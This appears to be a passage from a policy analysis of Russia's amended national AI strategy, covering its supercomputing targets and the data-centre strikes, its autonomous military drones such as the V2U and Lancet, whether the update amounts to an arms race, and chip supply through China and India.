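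LineShine shows that sanctions alone don't make the goal impossible. Tom's Hardware reports that it uses domestically designed processors and no accelerators, even though China is also under American export controls. But China built its chip industry over many years, with a huge home market to fund it. Russia can probably learn more from the smaller Japanese and Chinese projects that Абрамов and Абрамов recommend as models, which quickly produced their own accelerators. Russia would still need a manufacturer willing to make its accelerators.

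### What an exaflop would cost

Koposov's $6 billion for 100,000 to 150,000 chips works out to $40,000 to $60,000 per chip, including the rest of the machine. At those prices, 17,000 chips would cost roughly $0.7 billion to $1 billion, before any premium for getting around the sanctions.

Russia could afford that, but it would be a large sum compared with its civilian AI spending. In September 2023 the government announced just over 5 billion roubles to support AI, or about $55 million at the exchange rate TASS used when reporting the decree. The strategy's aim is for AI services to bring in 60 billion roubles a year by 2030, or $656 million at the same rate. Quantum computing, a more speculative technology, was to receive 41 billion roubles from public and private sources by the end of 2026.

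Companies bought most of the existing capacity for their own businesses. Абрамов and Абрамов describe the state's own supercomputing infrastructure as weakly developed. So the government set a target for machines that it mostly didn't own and couldn't directly order.

### Strikes on the data centres

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck Yandex and Sberbank data centres. Fire and smoke probably caused serious damage to all three Yandex supercomputers, according to *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), a T-invariant article in Meduza. Soot may have reached the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air. Cleaning could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

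Those three machines supplied 50 of the 73.6 petaflops in the 2022 baseline. If they are out of action, Russia has lost more than two-thirds of the capacity it was supposed to build on, at least for now. The sanctions make the strikes far more damaging, since a company with normal access to suppliers could order replacements.

The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported that the industry was already short of chips and electricity. Electricity matters more for a large AI industry than for the official target. Абрамов and Абрамов estimate that an exascale machine uses 15 to 30 megawatts, which one modest power station could provide. Russia also has a cold climate and cheap power, but the newspaper Независимая газета warned in a June 2026 headline that these were not enough for AI.

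The government has responded mostly with plans for buildings and organisations. In March 2026 Mishustin approved a supercomputing roadmap that involves several ministries, state corporations and Moscow State University, according to www1.ru (2026). The same report dates Putin's request to consider a national supercomputer centre to April 2025. AK&M's *Vladimir Putin instructed the Cabinet of Ministers to consider the creation* (2025) reported such an instruction in December, so either Putin asked twice or one of the dates is wrong.

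After the strikes, Putin ordered a programme of new data centres in the coal regions of Kemerovo and Yakutia, with plans due by the end of 2026. Trapnell reported that Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, suggested putting them underground, including in disused mines. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Russian private data center facilities face strict new rules following Putin orders* that private data centres must also reserve 10 percent of their capacity for the state. This gives officials a claim on existing computers but doesn't add any. Mines would protect new computers, but Russia would still have to obtain the chips for them.

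### Which targets are on course

According to HSE University, the government announced a survey of organisations and public bodies to calculate the strategy's indicators. No results seem to be public, so any assessment has to rely on indirect evidence.

Russia is almost certainly off course for its computing target. Steady growth from the 2022 baseline would have brought it to about 0.27 exaflop by the end of 2026. No known Russian purchase comes close to providing an increase that large at 64-bit precision, and the October strikes probably reduced the total. Russia could still recover by 2030 if the sanctions ended or China agreed to sell it a large machine. It could also meet the target by counting operations at a lower precision.

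The rouble targets are easier to meet. AI services need to grow by about 22 percent a year and organisations' spending by about 27 percent, and inflation will account for part of that growth unless the government adjusts the figures for it. The target for workers' skills looks the most ambitious, at 16 times the 2022 level, but its difficulty depends heavily on how the survey defines a skill. Reaching 80 percent is conceivable if using a chatbot at work counts, but probably not if workers have to show that they can check its answers.

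The number of AI graduates in 2030 is already largely settled. Students who finish a four-year degree that year started it in the autumn of 2026, so universities know how many enrolled in AI courses. Shorter master's programmes could still add to the total.

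## Military uses and the arms-race reading of the update

The amended strategy contains very little about defence. National security has been one of its three aims since 2019, but none of the ten indicators added in 2024 counts a weapon or a military system. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, nevertheless treats the strategy as dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Bondar thinks gains in civilian AI very probably reach the armed forces, because Russia runs a wartime economy and keeps its military programmes secret. That is a reasonable guess about the strategy's effects, but it doesn't show what the drafters intended.

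### The rule on life-and-death decisions

The strategy bans leaving decisions about a person's life or health to AI. Taken literally, this would forbid a drone to choose whom to attack. It would also forbid a driverless car to brake on its own, so the drafters can't have meant it quite literally.

The April 2024 summary of Russian AI law lists the rule among seven principles for the legal regulation of AI. It therefore guides the people who draft laws, and probably doesn't bind commanders until a law or a military order repeats it. The summary mentions no exemption for the armed forces, but the drafters don't seem to have had them in mind. An older safety principle in the 2019 strategy forbids using AI to deliberately harm "citizens and legal entities", which sounds much more like a rule about fraud than about war.

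The draft AI law that Russia published for discussion in March 2026 explicitly exempted defence and security, according to Bondar. The draft was due to take effect in September 2027, but the law now in force reportedly took effect a year earlier, so the final text may differ and may not include the exemption.

Russia's position at the United Nations is also fairly good evidence that its officials don't apply the rule to the military. Its diplomats have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. In December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on such weapons, which 166 states supported. A government that thought its own strategy barred these weapons would give up little by accepting an international ban, and the ban would bind its rivals too. A state can also reject a treaty because it expects others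 to cheat, so the evidence is not conclusive.

### A separate military track

The Defence Ministry plans much of its AI work outside the national strategy. In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian military technology, identifies two guiding documents, a classified robotics programme from 2014 and a concept for AI weapons that the ministry adopted in July 2022. The ministry also set up an AI department in 2022, and the concept became public at the United Nations in March 2023. Both documents predate Putin's January 2023 order to revise the national strategy, so the ministry didn't need the update to begin this work.

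Russia's civilian and military AI efforts have since moved closer together. In June 2025 Putin ordered that the next State Armament Programme, a classified ten-year plan for re-equipping the forces, focus on advanced technology, particularly AI. The presidential commission on AI created in February 2026 includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, Russia's security service, alongside technology companies such as Yandex. In June 2026 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, called military AI one of his ministry's priority projects, according to *Así es como Rusia implanta la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik Mundo.

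The Russian military has lowered its ambitions for command systems. For about two decades, the defence ministry worked towards a single automated network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a shift to separate tools for particular battlefield tasks. The most successful seems to be Glaz/Groza, which turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery and cuts the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. This matters because drones now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, according to a deputy head of Russia's drone forces.

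The ministry has also announced Svod, a system meant to give front-line units a shared picture of the battlefield, with field trials planned for autumn 2025. An earlier system with a similar purpose reached production by 2018 but had unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. Svod is best treated as unproven until there is evidence from combat.

Russian doctrine limits AI in command to processing sensor data and advising commanders, who keep the authority to decide. Bendett also found that Russian military thinkers want humans firmly in the loop for now. But he told Fox News that Russian developers imagine slowly moving to a point where humans "are going to be involved as little as possible". Some Russian drones already seem to operate with minimal human involvement.

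### What the drones can do

Bendett wrote in May 2024, three months after Putin signed Decree No. 124, that it was hard to tell whether the ministry had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. The evidence is much better now, and much of it comes from Ukrainian examinations of captured drones. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look both reckless and formidable, but findings based on captured hardware are harder to exaggerate than claims in a press release.

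A manufacturer's claims can be poor evidence of what its drones can do. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a private maker of large drones, presented Grom, an unmanned combat aircraft that was supposed to direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Grom was still in development in 2024, and Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat. Kronshtadt's Orion drone flies in Ukraine, but Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found no onboard computer of the kind that advanced AI usually needs.

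The Lancet, a loitering munition that circles until there is a target and then dives into it, is harder to judge. Its maker, ZALA Aero, says it struck a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a human had steered the final approach. One Lancet operator has described an AI aid called "Ira" that takes over at the end of an attack. Bondar connects it with IRRA, the software ZALA uses to inspect energy infrastructure and spot fires. The connection is plausible but rests mostly on the similar names.

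The Molniya uses much simpler AI on a much larger scale. Volunteers first built it in garages out of foam and plywood, and the state later paid for mass production. Once an operator locks on to a target, a basic vision program keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the signal. The program tracks contrast and movement and doesn't identify the target.

In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. A Lancet costs around $50,000, and the best-equipped Molniya costs about $5,000. The Molniyas launched that month therefore cost at most about $11 million, compared with about $20 million for the Lancets.

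The best evidence of a drone that chooses its own targets comes from the V2U. Ukrainian engineers found mobile-network modems in V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Without a link, nobody can steer the drone or approve a target after launch. A small onboard Nvidia computer runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds and labels objects in images. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

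Bondar cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. V2Us intercepted over the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have been involved, which weakens the incident as evidence for Bondar's case.

On 6 July 2026, a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to Dubow's opinion piece *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026), which relies on reporting by The New York Times. Dubow thinks it may be the first time Russia has used a drone whose onboard AI made the whole decision to attack.

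In August 2026 the deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said that Russian forces were expanding their use of drones that can find and destroy targets on their own, according to Sputnik's Arabic service. The ministry's claim would prove little by itself, but it matches what Ukrainian engineers found. If the strategy's rule on life and health applied to the armed forces, it would forbid using such drones.

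### Is the update part of an arms race?

In an arms race, rivals build up their forces in response to one another. Two countries that both buy AI because it is useful aren't in an arms race, and neither is a country whose rival ignores its buildup.

The 2024 update would be a move in an arms race only if Russian leaders saw AI as a contest for power and the update served that contest. The computers and specialists it pays for would also have to strengthen the military, and rivals would have to respond in kind.

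Putin has talked about AI as a contest. Dubow quotes his best-known remark, from 2017, as "whoever leads in AI will rule the world." But Putin was speaking to schoolchildren, and he added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its technology if it came to lead. According to Bendett, the Russian military decides what AI research to fund partly by looking at the priorities of the United States and NATO, which is firmer evidence that Russia watches its rivals. *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security*, by the Russian computer scientist Zatsarinny, likewise focuses on American policy when surveying world trends.

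It is much less clear that the update serves this contest. In a report summarised by CSET (2022), a Russian think tank found that the country's AI industry was lagging and recommended three to five times as much research funding. The 2024 targets for graduates, research papers and sales look like an effort to catch up. CNA, an American research organisation, similarly concluded that Russia may not be a primary driver of AI innovation but does invest in exploiting it.

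Bondar argues that the amended strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and doesn't position Russia as a competitor in frontier AI (the most capable general models). This understates the text's ambition, since the strategy still aims for a leading position globally. But it describes Russian practice well, because Russian developers mostly build on foreign open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Industrial policy meant to help Russia catch up explains the update better than an arms race does.

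Whether civilian investment strengthens the military depends on the kind of investment. Skills and software transfer easily to military use. Bondar found that companies selling to both civilian and military markets integrated AI most successfully, because they had more data and more chances to test their products. The Defence Ministry is giving developers data on the combat use of drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

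Supercomputers matter much less for drones. The versions of YOLOv5 have between about 2 million and 140 million parameters, while the strategy cites models with more than a trillion. Ultralytics, which develops YOLOv5, says the standard versions train in one to eight days on a single Nvidia V100, a chip released in 2017. A drone maker could do that without any of the capacity in the exaflop target. It would have more trouble getting good combat footage and thousands of small computers for the drones.

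The Russian military's assessment of its own technology supports this. According to CSIS, the military rates its image and sound processing at 6 to 9 on a nine-point readiness scale, but its language processing at only 1 to 3. The main novelty of Decree No. 124 was its promotion of large generative models, a kind of AI the military was barely ready to use. That may change, because developers are already adapting open-weight language models for military use. Running these models takes far more computing power than guiding a drone.

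Bondar credits the strategy's practical orientation with progress on the battlefield, but the case studies in the same report make that doubtful. The Molniya came from volunteers, and the V2U depends on a commercial American chip and free software. The government's support for mass production clearly helped the Molniya, but the AI strategy's research and computing targets contributed little to it.

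Russia and Ukraine are in an arms race, with each adapting to the other. Ukraine is pushing battlefield AI to counter Russia, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* The Ukrainian outlet DSnews reported in October 2026 that Ukraine's air force says it uses AI in automated gun turrets. Ukrainian jamming made radio links unreliable, and Russia adapted by building later V2Us without them.

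Russia may currently be ahead of Ukraine in using AI in drones. In September 2026 the Russian state outlet RT reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, had said Russia had overtaken his country. His concession is more convincing than Russian praise for Russian weapons, though he may also have wanted to alarm officials in Kyiv into spending more.

The reaction is weaker farther from the front. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, argues that American procurement is too slow to keep up as China and Russia adapt. It calls for a response, and in Russia's case the reason is combat experience. No government seems to have expanded a military programme because of Decree No. 124. The arms-race reading fits the drone war in Ukraine well, but not the strategy.

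Bendett warns that even if Russia doesn't compete at the frontier, seeing itself fall behind the West may make it feel more vulnerable and take greater risks in deploying AI. Russia has kept developing and using the V2U despite civilian casualties, which is consistent with this warning. If Bendett is right, export controls could slow Russian AI but also make Russia less careful with the AI it has.

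### Cooperation with China

China is Russia's main way around those controls. In February 2024, the month of the decree, officials from the two countries said publicly that they had discussed doctrine and initiatives for the military use of AI. In January 2025, Putin told Sberbank to expand its cooperation with Chinese partners. The military results of such projects are mostly hidden, but trade has clearly helped Russia. After 2022, Western countries' direct exports of restricted electronics to Russia fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong grew.

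This helps to explain what Ukrainian investigators find inside Russian drones. Bondar analysed 705 recovered components relevant to AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies had made about 56 percent of them and Chinese companies less than 9 percent. China is more important as a route for this kind of hardware than as a manufacturer of it.

Russia has also obtained restricted technology through India. According to reports in 2024, India was the largest supplier after China, and its shipments included servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other advanced components. At the $40,000 to $60,000 per chip estimated for Russia's planned supercomputers, that sum would buy 5,000 to 7,500 H100s, or roughly 0.3 to 0.45 exaflop at 64-bit precision. If the servers contain chips of that class and are running in Russia, the country is much closer to its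 2030 target than its publicly known supercomputers suggest.

Relying on China replaces one dependence with another. Bendett expected Russia to rely on China for AI policy as well as technology, and Bondar calls the relationship asymmetric, with China in the dominant technological position. This dependence matters more for chips than for models already downloaded. Russians can keep using their copies of Qwen and DeepSeek, but China could restrict the flow of chips, and Russia would then have to find other intermediaries or use up its stocks.

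China has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few restrictions as possible. That disagreement gives Beijing a ready reason to hold back help with drones like the V2U, though China may not let it interfere with a profitable trade.

Russia can offer combat data in return. The US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM, 2025) found that China, Iran and North Korea were learning from the use of AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. Russian data would be valuable to China's army, which has not fought a major war since 1979. But Chinese officers can learn a good deal just by watching the war, while Russia needs a steady supply of chips to keep building drones.

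A government at war is much better off with a supplier that might cut it off than with one that already has. The Indian route is a useful backup even if it carries less, although the United States has already sanctioned some of the companies involved.
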